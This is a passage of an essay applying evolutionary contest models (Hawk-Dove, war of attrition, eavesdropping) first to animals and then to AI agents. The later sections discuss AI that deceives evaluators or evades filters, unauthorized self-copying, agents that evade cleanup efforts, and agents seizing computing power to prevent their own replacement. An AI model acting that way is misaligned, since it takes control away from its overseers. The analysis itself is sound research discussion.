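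In Panama, a different species of *Pegoscapus* pollinates the same species of fig. Dunn and colleagues saw aggression in only one of nine staged pairs there, and it was limited to bites at the air. They found injuries in three of 48 figs with more than one female, and none of the wasps had been decapitated. Panamanian figs have about 325 flowers for each female that enters, compared with 96 in Brazil, and a female gains little by killing a rival when there are plenty of flowers.

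Each staged pair shared one half of a fig that the researchers had cut open. Whole figs contain an average of 400 flowers in Panama and 376 in Brazil, so each pair had roughly 200 flowers in both places. Yet most of the Brazilian wasps fought and most of the Panamanian wasps did not, so the wasps were apparently not responding to how crowded that particular fig was. More likely, selection had adapted each species to the crowding it usually meets, although a comparison of two species can't rule out other differences between them as the cause.

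### Queens that fight for a colony

Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony. Leimar and McNamara note that the queens fight even though they are probably relatives.

Queens of the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, are usually unrelated, and they cooperate before they fight. *Colony co-founding in ants is an active process by queens* (Aron and Deneubourg, 2020) reports that groups of two to five queens start 18–25% of new colonies. After the first workers emerge, the queens fight until only one is left. The losers leave no offspring that can reproduce, because the colony has so far produced only workers.

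Even so, queens seem to seek each other out. Aron and Deneubourg gave pairs of newly mated queens a choice of two empty chambers. In the 34 trials in which both queens took shelter, they chose the same chamber 91% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

An ant queen may do better founding a nest with a queen she will later fight than founding one alone, because new colonies often fail, up to 99% of the time in some species. If two queens are equally likely to win the later fight, sharing a nest benefits each only if it more than doubles the colony's chance of success. Teggers, Deegener and Libbrecht (2021), in *Fecundity determines the outcome of founding queen associations in ants*, found that pairs of queens produced their first worker sooner, and more workers in total, than single queens. They think the larvae grew faster because there were more eggs to eat.

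The change from cooperation to fighting fits the idea that behavior depends on the value of the prize and of the future. Before there are workers, a queen that kills her partner loses help when the colony needs it most. Once workers can feed the colony, the partner is mainly a competitor. By then a founding queen can hardly leave, because she has no wings and has used up much of her stored fat and wing muscle to raise the first brood.

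Teggers and colleagues also tested which queen survives. They formed 35 pairs of similar-sized queens in which one queen had produced many more eggs and larvae than the other. They gave every pair pupae from other colonies, so that no worker could favor its own mother. One queen died in 28 of the pairs, and the more fertile queen survived in 21 of those. In pairs matched for fertility, the larger queen survived in 17 of 27 cases, a result that could easily be due to chance.

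The researchers did not see who started the fights. Workers may have attacked the less fertile queen, and some of the queens that died may have been in poor health. The experiment therefore shows which queens tend to survive, but not that they defeated their rivals in a fight.

Lethal contests also affect the evolution of weapons. According to Nautilus' *What Darwin Overlooked About Fighting Female Animals* (2016), queens of the ant *Messor pergandei* that fight have heads 5–15% wider than queens that do not, and the queen with the broader head and stronger jaws usually wins. Leimar and McNamara point out that the stings of honeybee queens and the jaws of male fig wasps have evolved for injuring or killing, not for display.

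### Where not to expect restraint

Lethal fighting is likely when an animal that leaves a contest has little chance of breeding later. This may be because its life is short, because it is confined or, as Grafen showed, because a convention permanently excludes some animals from breeding. Males of the parasitic wasp *Anastatus disparis* live only five to eight days in the field, and *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis* argues that each mating therefore makes up a large share of a male's lifetime success.

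A poor future favors lethal fighting only if the winner also gains a great deal from its rival's death. The Panamanian wasps rarely hurt each other, even though they are probably no more likely than the Brazilian ones to find a second fig. The gain is most likely to be large when the prize is compact and one animal can take all of it. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* lists these conditions together: a low expected future, a resource concentrated in valuable masses, and competitors that cannot leave it.

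The worm *Steinernema longicaudum* meets all of them. It breeds only inside an insect it has invaded, and males kill rivals there by coiling around them and squeezing until their organs rupture. Science News reports that a male that eliminates his rivals may have hundreds of thousands of descendants in a single insect.

Caribou are much larger than fig wasps and have antlers that can kill, but a male that backs down can usually compete again. Of about 1,308 sparring matches that researchers watched in Alaska, only six turned into violent fights. Size and weapons are therefore poor guides to how often animals kill each other. Even when most members of a species show restraint, some may not. An old male in his last breeding season, or a small one that will never win by display, may have as little to lose as a male fig wasp.

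## Whether selection favors commitment to escalate

A fig wasp that fights to the death needs no commitment, because leaving would gain it nothing. Commitment matters when backing down would be the better choice at that moment, as when an animal faces an equally strong Hawk with V = 40 and C = 100. An animal that fights anyway can do well only if others know it will and therefore avoid it.

### Feigned rage

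In Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 simulation, the best reply to a Hawk was to retreat at once. So if a few animals fight recklessly against everyone, the rest gain by recognizing and avoiding them. But then any animal gains by looking reckless, whether or not it would really fight to the end. Maynard Smith and Price thought this might be why some threat displays look like uncontrollable fury. Once most of the fury is fake, selection favors animals that partly discount it and call the bluff.

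Suppose an animal meets a rival of equal strength that appears furious. If the fury is real, attacking averages −30. If it is fake, the rival flees and the attacker gets 40. Leaving gets 0, so attacking is better when more than about 43% of such rivals are faking. Below that level feigned rage works, so it should become more common until opponents start to test it by attacking.

Maynard Smith and Price concluded that an animal might benefit from being "maniacal in an easily recognisable way that could not be counterfeited". They suggested musth as an example, a periodic state of heightened aggression in adult male elephants. During musth, a dark fluid runs down the bull's face from glands at his temples, and other elephants avoid him.

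### What musth shows

Researchers first observed musth in African savanna elephants in 1981, in Kenya's Amboseli National Park. Fluid from the temporal glands is a poor sign of musth because females, juveniles and even calves also secrete it, as Poole and Moss report in *Musth discovered in the African elephant*. A bull in musth also dribbles urine continually.

*The impact of competition on elephant musth strategies* (Wyse, Hardy and colleagues, 2017) reports that the larger bull usually wins if both are in musth or neither is, but a smaller bull in musth can beat a larger one that is not. Contests between bulls in musth consist mainly of threats and rarely turn into potentially lethal fights. This fits the 1973 idea that a visible state can make a stronger rival give way.

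It does not show that a bull in musth will fight whatever happens. If the larger of two such bulls usually wins and serious fights are rare, the smaller one must usually back down. *Morphometrics and behavior of a wild Asian elephant exhibiting disproportionate dwarfism* describes a full-sized bull showing signs of early musth that fought a dwarf bull for several hours, then began moving away and sometimes running. The observers did not see how the contest ended.

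The timing of musth also suggests that bulls avoid stronger rivals. Wyse and colleagues modeled males of three sizes that choose when to be in musth, assuming that the largest male present always wins. The model predicted that large males would concentrate in the months with the most fertile females, medium males in the dry season, and small males in the wet-season months with the fewest fertile females. This resembles the pattern at Amboseli, although the main version of the model leaves out the risk of injury.

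Musth may also affect other males less than is commonly thought. *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants* reports that adult males retreated significantly more often when bulls in musth and young males were both present. When bulls in musth were present without young males, the increases in retreat, vigilance and aggression were not statistically significant.

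Musth might work without any commitment, by making victory more valuable. Females prefer bulls in musth and sometimes resist others, so a bull in musth has more to gain from driving off a rival. If V rises from 40 to 120 while C stays at 100, fighting an equal yields an average payoff of 10, and the bull should fight even an opponent that is certain to fight back. Musth may also reveal physical condition. *Endocrine Correlates of Musth in Free-Ranging Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* mentions a proposal that musth burdens the immune system in a way only a healthy bull could tolerate. Either explanation fits the evidence at least as well as madness does.

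### Visible Hawks among flexible agents

Suppose some agents are committed to escalate and carry a sign of that commitment that no one can fake. All other agents are flexible. They yield to committed Hawks and play ordinary Hawk-Dove among themselves. With the usual payoffs of V = 40 and C = 100, used here for illustration, flexible agents escalate against each other 40% of the time and get an average payoff of 12 from these contests.

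A lone committed Hawk gets 40 from every contest, more than three times what the others average, so committed Hawks spread. As they do, they meet each other more often. If h is their share of the population, the average payoffs are

Committed Hawk: −30h + 40(1 − h) = 40 − 70h

Flexible agent: 0h + 12(1 − h) = 12 − 12h.

Committed Hawks and flexible agents do equally well when the share of committed Hawks, h, is 28/58, or about 48%. Flexible agents do better when the share is higher, and committed Hawks do better when it is lower.

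| | Everyone flexible | Visible committed Hawks present |
|---|---|---|
| Share of committed Hawks | 0% | 48% |
| Contests in which both sides escalate | 16% | 28% |
| Average payoff | 12 | 6.2 |

Selection therefore favors commitment here, but only up to a point, and everyone ends up worse off, including the committed Hawks. Most of the fights (23 of the 28 percentage points) are between two committed Hawks, because neither can respond to the other's sign.

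Unlike lifelong Hawks in the basic game, these Hawks benefit from being visibly committed, even when recognition is imperfect. If flexible agents recognize a rare committed Hawk only half the time, its average payoff is still 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 12 = 26.

### When others refuse to yield

The advantage disappears if flexible agents ignore the sign and escalate against committed Hawks 40% of the time, as they do against anyone else. A committed Hawk then averages 12 against a flexible agent, the same as flexible agents average against each other. Against a committed Hawk, however, another committed Hawk averages −30 and a flexible agent averages −12, so committed Hawks decline.

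Only part of the population has to refuse. If a fraction r always fights back and the rest yield, a rare committed Hawk averages 40 − 70r, which is below 12 when r is more than 40%.

But refusing to yield is hard to maintain. Against a committed Hawk, an agent that fights back averages −30, one that ignores the sign averages −12, and one that yields gets 0. Selection therefore favors yielding as long as any committed Hawks remain. Once they are gone, refusers and yielders do equally well, so refusal can be lost through drift, as untested retaliation is among Retaliators, and committed Hawks can then return.

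Refusal does better against aggressors that choose their targets. Suppose an aggressor can tell which agents yield, attacks only those, and plays ordinary Hawk-Dove with the rest. Against it, a known refuser gets an average payoff of 12 and a known yielder gets 0. Selection then favors refusal, but only because the aggressor is not fully committed and a firm opponent can change its behavior.

### Mimics and secret handshakes

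Economists study similar questions using models in which preferences evolve. Agents pursue what they want, but selection acts on the payoffs they receive. Heller and Mohlin (2019) review this literature in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*. A preference that looks irrational, such as a taste for revenge, can spread if others see it and treat its owner better. But as with feigned rage, a mimic can display the preference without ever acting on it.

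Heller and Mohlin therefore let the ability to deceive evolve too. Agents with greater cognitive ability can sometimes hide their preferences and intentions from less able opponents, but this ability reduces their fitness. In matches without deception, each side sees the other's preferences. Except in games with exact ties in their payoffs, a population can then be stable only if its members get the largest possible combined payoff.

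Hawk-Dove has such a tie, because the combined payoff is 40 whether two Doves share the prize or one agent yields it. The argument behind the theorem is still relevant to the population with 48% committed Hawks. A mutant could treat everyone else as a committed Hawk does but recognize other mutants and display peacefully with them. It would earn the same as a committed Hawk against everyone else and average 20 instead of −30 against other mutants, so it would replace the committed Hawks. The economist Arthur Robson called this a secret handshake.

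Deception also limits which peaceful outcomes are stable. Under further mild assumptions, Heller and Mohlin show that an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from breaking it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. To find this cost, they divide the fitness lost at each higher level of ability by the chance that that level deceives an agent of the lowest level, and take the smallest result. For example, if breaking a peaceful arrangement gains 20 and the level with the smallest result deceives such agents half the time, the arrangement is stable only if that level reduces fitness by more than 10.

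### Announcing how long one will persist

Maynard Smith had already considered a milder form of commitment in 1974. He asked whether an animal in the war of attrition could gain by announcing how long it would persist, if it could not then change its mind. He pointed out that the announcement would have to be accurate, since otherwise every animal would announce that it would go on forever.

Maynard Smith argued that selection would not favor accurately announcing a willingness to spend more than the prize's value, V, even though a rival appears foolish to compete with such an animal. Suppose rivals ignore the announcement and choose their persistence at random from the usual exponential distribution. The announcer then averages 0, like everyone else, and does worse than its rivals once announcers start to meet each other. He also considered rivals that ignore only announcements above V and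 outlast anyone who announces less. No kind of announcer is stable against them, and he concluded that selection would prevent displays from revealing how long an animal will continue.

The argument depends on animals that go on ignoring announcements even when this lowers their payoff. Suppose V is 40 and some animals announce a limit of 60. "Ignorers" choose their persistence as if they had heard nothing. "Yielders" leave at once when they meet an announcer and otherwise behave like ignorers. The formulas from the war of attrition give these average payoffs to the strategy on the left:

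| | Against an ignorer | Against a yielder | Against an announcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorer | 0 | 0 | −22 |
| Yielder | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announcer | 0 | 40 | −40 |

If there are no announcers, yielders do as well as ignorers, so they can increase by drift. If mutation occasionally produces an announcer, yielders do better than ignorers. Once yielders outnumber announcers, announcers average more than 0 and spread. The population can settle at half announcers and half yielders. A rare ignorer would average −11 in that population, so ignorers cannot return.

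A yielding mutant therefore undermines the 1974 conclusion. Ignoring announcements is only neutrally stable, like refusing to yield to visible Hawks. But announcers gain nothing in the end, because both types average 0 in the new population, and one contest in four is a struggle between two announcers, who average −40. Selection would also favor ever longer announced limits, since an announcer with a limit of 61 beats one with a limit of 60 and averages −20 instead of −40.

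Maynard Smith's conclusion may still hold for most real displays, because it is hard to see how a fish could prove that it will not change its mind. His first point, that an announcement must be accurate, is a stronger reason to expect animals to hide their intentions than the claim that announcing them never benefits the animal.

### Fighting in front of an audience

An animal without a special sign can still become known for winning. In 2001 Rufus Johnstone added eavesdroppers to the Hawk-Dove game. An eavesdropper watches other animals' contests, then plays Dove against an animal that won its last contest and Hawk against one that lost. *Information and aggression in fishes* reviews evidence that fish which watch a fight treat the contestants differently afterward.

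Johnstone found that eavesdropping increases fighting, even though it helps animals avoid dangerous opponents. As he explained in Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*, an animal that wins is more likely to win again because its next opponent is less likely to escalate. This reputation makes winning more valuable and so favors aggression.

Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, give formulas for the stable population. For V = 40 and C = 100, the formulas and the rules of the game imply:

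| | Without eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 40% | 40% |
| Doves | 60% | 14% |
| Eavesdroppers | 0% | 46% |
| How often an animal plays Hawk | 40% | 63% |
| Contests in which both sides escalate | 16% | 33% |
| Average payoff | 12 | 3.7 |

The share of Hawks does not change, but eavesdroppers replace most of the Doves and attack about half of their opponents. If animals played Hawk at random 63% of the time, both sides would escalate in 40% of contests. The actual rate is lower because eavesdroppers avoid recent winners. But aggression rises so much overall that fights are twice as common as they are without eavesdroppers.

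In this example, a reputation is worth nearly as much as the prize. Against an eavesdropper, a Hawk that has just won gets 40, while one that has just lost averages −30. Since 46% of opponents are eavesdroppers, winning rather than losing raises a Hawk's expected payoff in the next contest by 0.46 × 70, or about 32.

Baker and colleagues also studied contests between relatives. Eavesdropping was most common at intermediate levels of relatedness if the prize was valuable enough compared with the cost of fighting. If relatedness was high enough, Doves took over and fighting stopped.

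In Johnstone's model all animals are equally strong, so a past victory is luck and doesn't help predict who would win the next fight. *Social Eavesdropping* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2007) instead assumes that strength varies, that the stronger animal always wins, and that fights between close rivals are more damaging. In each group of three animals, two fight while the third watches, and the watcher then challenges the loser.

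Under these assumptions, eavesdropping reduces fighting. A victory is now evidence of strength, so a fairly weak animal does better to avoid a known winner. An animal that has lost to the loser of the first fight should never challenge the winner, because it cannot win. The effect disappears if all animals are equally strong.

In both models, an audience makes a victory more valuable to the winner, but the models differ in how much the audience learns. Most animals vary in strength, so the 2007 model is probably the better guide to them, though it covers only groups of three and excludes the weakest animals from the start. Johnstone's result applies best to opponents with nearly equal abilities. Neither model includes agents that watch how an opponent fights and work out whether it is committed. In both, an agent that kept fighting after it should have given up would gain a reputation only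 if it won.

### Obstinate bargainers

In bargaining, refusing to back down usually causes delay rather than injury. Many economic models of reputation assume that a few bargainers are obstinate. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* describes them as players who never waver from their initial demands. Flexible bargainers can gain by imitating them. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) found that people imitated the obstinate types built into the game, broadly as the theory predicts.

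Such models do not explain why anyone is obstinate to begin with. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, looked for an evolutionary explanation. They assumed that rational players lose a little fitness because their behavior is more sophisticated. However small this loss, a population with no obstinate players is not evolutionarily stable.

In a simplified case, pairs of players divide a prize of 40. Rational players always agree on 20 each, but working out what to do reduces each player's payoff by 0.1. A mutant that always demands 20 without deliberating gets the same share and avoids this loss, so it spreads. If other obstinate players always demand 30, two of them can never agree and get nothing. A flexible player can give way to such an opponent and get 10, so selection favors flexibility when enough opponents demand 30.

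The mutant that demands 20 does well because it is simple, not because it frightens opponents into concessions as visible Hawks do. Selection can therefore maintain agents that never back down even if this wins them nothing extra.

Obstinate players do not necessarily cause costly disputes either. In an earlier version of the paper, Abreu and Sethi (2001) reported that outcomes in stable populations could range from immediate agreement to the loss of the whole prize through delay. Obstinate players were most common near these two extremes, so one cannot tell from their number alone how much conflict there is.

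### Fixed actions and the cost of complexity

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022), in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, put agents with evolving preferences into the same model as agents that always take one fixed action. Everyone can see an opponent's preferences or fixed action. A rational agent chooses the best response to its opponent, but it may care about the opponent's payoff as well as its own. It maximizes

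own payoff + α × opponent's payoff,

so it is altruistic if α is positive and spiteful if α is negative. Selection still depends only on the agent's own payoff.

In their main example, each player chooses a level of effort a. If the opponent chooses b, the player's payoff is a(κb + m − a), where m is a positive constant and κ measures how one player's effort affects the other. When κ is negative, effort harms the opponent, as when two boats fish the same waters. With m = 1 and κ = −0.5, two selfish players get 0.160 each. A mildly spiteful player, with α = −0.2, gets 0.161 against a selfish one, whose payoff falls to 0.156. Spite works as a commitment here because the selfish player knows that the spiteful one will work harder, and so cuts its own effort. Two spiteful players get only 0.156 each, but neither would gain by becoming selfish.

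In earlier models, which allowed only rational agents, these spiteful preferences were the unique ESS. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that this no longer holds when agents can also have fixed actions. An agent whose fixed action is the one spiteful agents play against each other gets the same payoff as they do, so spiteful preferences are only neutrally stable. A population that always plays the selfish equilibrium action is also neutrally stable.

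This tie breaks if the complexity of choosing a best response reduces fitness even slightly. The unique ESS is then an agent that always plays the selfish equilibrium action and ignores its opponent's preferences. Spite no longer has any effect on opponents, so it disappears.

This proof does not cover Hawk-Dove, because it assumes that any two rational agents have exactly one equilibrium and that every action has exactly one best reply. When V is less than C, Hawk-Dove fails both assumptions. Selfish players have three equilibria: the first plays Hawk and the second Dove, the reverse, or both play Hawk with probability V/C. Hawk and Dove are also equally good replies to an opponent that plays Hawk with probability V/C. The theorem therefore can't be used to determine which fixed action selection would favor.

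In Hawk-Dove, a small penalty for complexity slightly raises the share of committed Hawks but does not eliminate flexible agents. The flexible agents in the example of visible Hawks correspond to selfish rational agents, assuming they play the mixed equilibrium with each other. If each of them loses 1 unit per contest for its greater complexity, the share of committed Hawks rises from 48% to 50%, and everyone averages 5. Fixed-action Doves cannot invade, because they would average 0. A population of only fixed-action Hawks and Doves is unstable, because both types average 12, while a rational mutant that plays Dove against Hawks and Hawk against Doves averages 0.6 × 40 − 1 = 23.

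Most agents face more than one kind of dispute. An agent with a separate fixed action for each game has more to learn and remember than a rational agent, which can apply the same preferences to every game. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents that played two versions of the effort game. If each additional action reduced fitness enough, rational agents with altruistic or spiteful preferences took over again. When effort harmed the opponent in nine games out of ten, combined payoffs were close to the lowest possible. The paper suggests that AI agents trained together by reinforcement learning might acquire such preferences in a similar way, if their tasks meet the model's assumptions.

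Complexity also makes secret handshakes less likely. An agent that imitates hostile residents and cooperates with its own kind must tell the two apart and use a different rule for each. If this reduces its fitness more than playing a simple fixed action would, the agent cannot invade a population that always plays the selfish equilibrium action. DiGiovanni and colleagues conjecture that the same holds in many games. Wasteful behavior may therefore last longer than Heller and Mohlin's theorem suggests.

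Spite can also make an agent escalate in Hawk-Dove. With V = 40 and C = 100, an agent that fights a Hawk expects −30 for itself and −30 for its opponent. If it yields, it gets 0 and the opponent gets 40. If α is the weight it gives its opponent's payoff, it prefers to fight when −30 − 30α is greater than 40α, or when α is below −3/7 (about −0.43). An agent this spiteful plays Hawk against every opponent. It is never tempted to back down, even though backing down from a Hawk would leave it with more offspring.

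## How AI agents are selected, and which assumptions of the models hold for them

The contest models require only that behavior with a higher payoff becomes more common, so the players need not be alive. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions on their own, can meet this condition in at least four ways. In each case, V and C depend on what makes an agent's behavior spread and on whether a lost fight slows that spread.

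### Four kinds of selection

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and a training algorithm adjusts it to favor those that earn a higher score. When AI systems train against each other, this score takes the place of offspring. Losing a simulated fight does no real harm, so C is whatever the developer's scoring rule subtracts for it. If the rule subtracts nothing, training favors always playing Hawk, however much damage the same behavior would do outside training.

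Scoring agents relative to their opponents also favors aggression. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, points out that such agents have a reason to sacrifice some of their own performance to harm a rival. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Suppose that V = 40, C = 100, and each agent's score is its own payoff minus the average payoff of all the others in training. The stable rate of playing Hawk then depends on the size of the group:

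| Agents in the group | How often they play Hawk |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 11 | 49% |
| 101 | 41% |

With only two agents, Hawk is better however large C is, because an injury lowers one agent's score and raises the other's by the same amount. In a large group, harming one opponent hardly changes the average, and the rate approaches the usual 40%. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the main concern is small training groups with relative scores. Clifton adds that AI systems might also learn a tendency toward conflict from data about people, whose biases can make them more combative than they would endorse on reflection.

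Developers also select among AI systems when they decide which models to release, withdraw or build on. A model's fitness is then the number of copies that run and its influence on later models. A lost fight usually harms a customer or a bystander, and that harm reduces the model's fitness only if the developer finds out and acts on it. Suppose a developer hears about every win but only one serious loss in four. A loss of 100 then counts as 25 on average, which is less than the prize of 40, so selection favors playing Hawk every time.

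Users also select agents when they copy setups (combinations of model, instructions and tools) that earn more. A setup's fitness is the number of people who adopt it. The owner bears the cost of a lost fight, so this resembles Hawk-Dove fairly closely if owners report losses as readily as gains. If they mostly advertise their gains, other users will again underestimate C.

Finally, an agent might copy itself onto other computers, which is the closest parallel to animal evolution. Its fitness is the number of copies that keep running, and when it is defeated, the agent itself loses computing power or is erased.

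The models assume that mutants are rare, which is doubtful in most of these cases because a developer can change a large part of the population with one update. Suppose all agents play Bourgeois and an update switches 60% of them to anti-Bourgeois. Anti-Bourgeois then takes over, although it could never have spread from a few mutants. An ESS's resistance to rare mutants therefore protects it less among AI agents than among animals.

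### Natural selection or domestication

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will favor selfish AI. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarize his argument and reply to it in *The Selfish Machine?*. Hendrycks started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. He argued that AI systems will meet all three, and that competition will push companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents, which he expects to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or partners who return favors, and Hendrycks thinks these are unlikely to protect people from far more capable machines.

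Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs bred by people meet them too. Many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kept aggressive animals from reproducing. On their account, a population is domesticated when people control its reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard. Because people can look ahead and choose the traits they want, selection need not favor selfishness.

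Market competition does not necessarily change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft and that even its designers poorly understand how it works inside, but breeders produced tame animals long before anyone understood genetics.

They consider the objection that an AI system might learn what its selectors want and hide its selfishness. They answer that such a system would already have to be selfish. Natural selection could produce this deception only if it built up over many generations without developers selecting against it effectively. This is a good answer to the claim that evolution will create selfish AI, but they acknowledge that it does not rule out deception that arises in some other way.

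Boudry and Friederich also concede that "domesticated" does not mean safe, because an army could deliberately select the most lethal systems. They further concede that AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision and compete for resources.

Domestication is a reason to expect an AI agent to obey its customer, but not to expect it to show restraint toward third parties in a contest. Some dogs are gentle with their owners and vicious toward everyone else because their breeders wanted them that way. Similarly, an agent that bargains or trades for a customer faces opponents who have no say in its selection, and the customer may want it to obey orders and also to play Hawk against everyone else.

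### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026, revived the dispute. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry had earlier written a well-known book on evolution with Maynard Smith. The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

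The paper argues that biology gives reason to expect danger from evolving AI well before it exceeds human intelligence. One of its examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites, deception and arms races evolved there without anyone designing them. The philosopher Boudry quotes the paper at length and answers it in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

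Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving toward the ecosystem scenario. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model modifies a coding agent from an archive, and the system tests whether the new version is useful. The agents can improve their own ability to write code this way. Boudry replies that this is breeding, because success still depends mainly on two sets of programming problems that people chose. He seems right that people control reproduction here, though they have less control than breeders usually do, since the agents design their own successors.

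The paper makes three main objections to the comparison with domestication:

- Farmers select cattle for milk or meat, which hardly affects how easy the animals are to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control".
- Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public. Even if its developer selected for docility, later users may select for virality, evasion of filters or the ability to attack.
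- Imperfect attempts to eliminate evolving AI favor whatever evades them, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

Boudry's answer to the first is that chess programs have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess program can act only on the board and has no influence over its own reproduction. He answers the second more convincingly, arguing that many breeders with different aims do not amount to blind selection and may produce many kinds of AI instead of one dominant, selfish kind. Still, some of those breeders will want aggressive agents, and in the Hawk-Dove game a few Hawks among Doves do very well.

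Boudry accepts the third objection, and the effect could be fast. If one self-copying agent in 1,000 is resistant to a cleanup that removes 99% of ordinary agents but only half of the resistant ones, resistant agents make up about 5% of the survivors after one cleanup and 71% after a second. Boudry nevertheless expects a manageable arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. But he and Friederich note in their paper that most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of variation, so decades of containing them provide little evidence about whether programs that evolve can be contained.

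*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because people can evaluate complex AI systems only by their behavior and may miss rare catastrophic failures. This problem applies to escalation because a Retaliator and a Dove behave identically until someone attacks. A developer who tests agents only against peaceful opponents therefore can't tell which kind they are selecting.

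The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they did so without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. Müller and colleagues agree that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible. The experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, but not that a population of them would compete over many generations, which the ecosystem scenario requires. Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralized and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of them works.

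### A mathematical model of AI that designs its successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a case between breeding and ecosystem evolution. AI systems design their successors, but people decide how much computing power each system's successors receive. If yₘ(t) is the abundance of program m in generation t, the abundance of program n in the next generation is

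yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t).

Here Qₙₘ is the probability that program m designs program n, and fₘ is m's fitness, the computing power people allocate to it. These programs form a tree that never returns to an earlier design, whereas biological mutations are small and roughly reversible.

Fitness need not increase in this model, because every program might design a worse one. Long-run outcomes depend on how successful a program's whole line of descendants is. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, fitness converges to the highest value the population can reach. If people reward both real ability and success at deceiving evaluators, selection increases both. Harris therefore suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task.

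This would remove one reason for deception, but it would not necessarily favor restraint. If the objective measure is how many prizes an agent wins, it rewards Hawks unless it also subtracts the damage they do. The model can't predict how often agents would escalate, because a program's fitness in it doesn't depend on what other programs do, as it must in a contest model.

### Losers restored from a copy

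An animal that dies in a fight loses its whole future, but an AI agent may lose only the work it has done since its last backup. This lowers C, the loss from defeat. Suppose restoring a defeated agent reduces its payoff by 10 instead of 100. The prize of 40 now exceeds C, so in Hawk-Dove both sides escalate in every contest, up from 16% of contests when C is 100. The agents' average payoff rises from 12 to 15. But if each fight also disrupts a service that people use, those people suffer about six times as many disruptions.

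This is an inference from the Hawk-Dove model, and it applies only to losses that a backup can repair. Restoring an agent from a backup doesn't recover stolen money or a customer's trust.

Copying can also raise C if all the copies share a reputation. Suppose one lost fight in 1,000 causes a scandal that leads the developer to withdraw a model running as 10,000 copies. Each lost fight then eliminates ten copies on average, while a fight to the death between animals eliminates one animal. Selection by developers could therefore produce more caution than natural selection, provided developers notice the fights.

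### Agents due for replacement

Animals with little future often fight to the death, and a male fig wasp that wins his last fight still fathers offspring. Developers replace their models frequently, but if a developer has already chosen an AI agent's successor, winning or losing another contest may not affect which behavior spreads, in which case selection favors neither Hawk nor Dove.

If the developer is still choosing which behavior to keep, and bases the choice on the agent's record, the agent's behavior may persist long after this version is gone. A damaging fight can prevent that, which is a reason for caution.

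The comparison with fig wasps works better for an agent that can prevent its own replacement, for instance by seizing computing power that its operator doesn't control. If its prospects after giving way are worth much less than what it would gain by winning, it should fight even when it will probably lose. Replacement therefore increases escalation mainly among agents that partly control their own survival or copying. This too is an inference, based on the value of the future.

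Training can create a similar problem without any threat of replacement. If every training contest ends before the consequences of fighting appear, the score omits those consequences and favors more aggression than scores from longer contests would.

### Opponents that are copies

AI agents may often meet copies of themselves, since many customers use the same model. Kin selection suggests that this should reduce fighting. If a share r of an agent's opponents are copies and the rest are unrelated, the stable probability of playing Hawk is

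(V/C) × (1 − r)/(1 + r).

With V = 40 and C = 100, this is 40% if no opponents are copies, 13% if half are, and 0% if all are. The calculation assumes that selection acts on the total success of all the copies, as when a developer judges a model by its overall results.

The benefit also disappears if training rewards each copy only for its own score and treats its opponent's behavior as fixed, as ordinary training against copies may do. This pushes the agents toward the usual 40%, even though they are identical. Nor is there a benefit if copies compete only with each other for a fixed number of places, as brother wasps do in a closed fig, because one copy's gain is then another's loss. The prediction that copies will fight less is an inference from kin selection, and it depends on how developers set up training and selection.

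### Commitments that others can inspect

The largest difference from animals may be that AI agents could prove what they will do. A bull elephant cannot prove to a rival that it is incapable of backing down. Clifton, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict involving advanced AI, describes two ways AI systems might provide such proof. They could let opponents inspect copies of them until the opponents understood their commitments, or two systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement.

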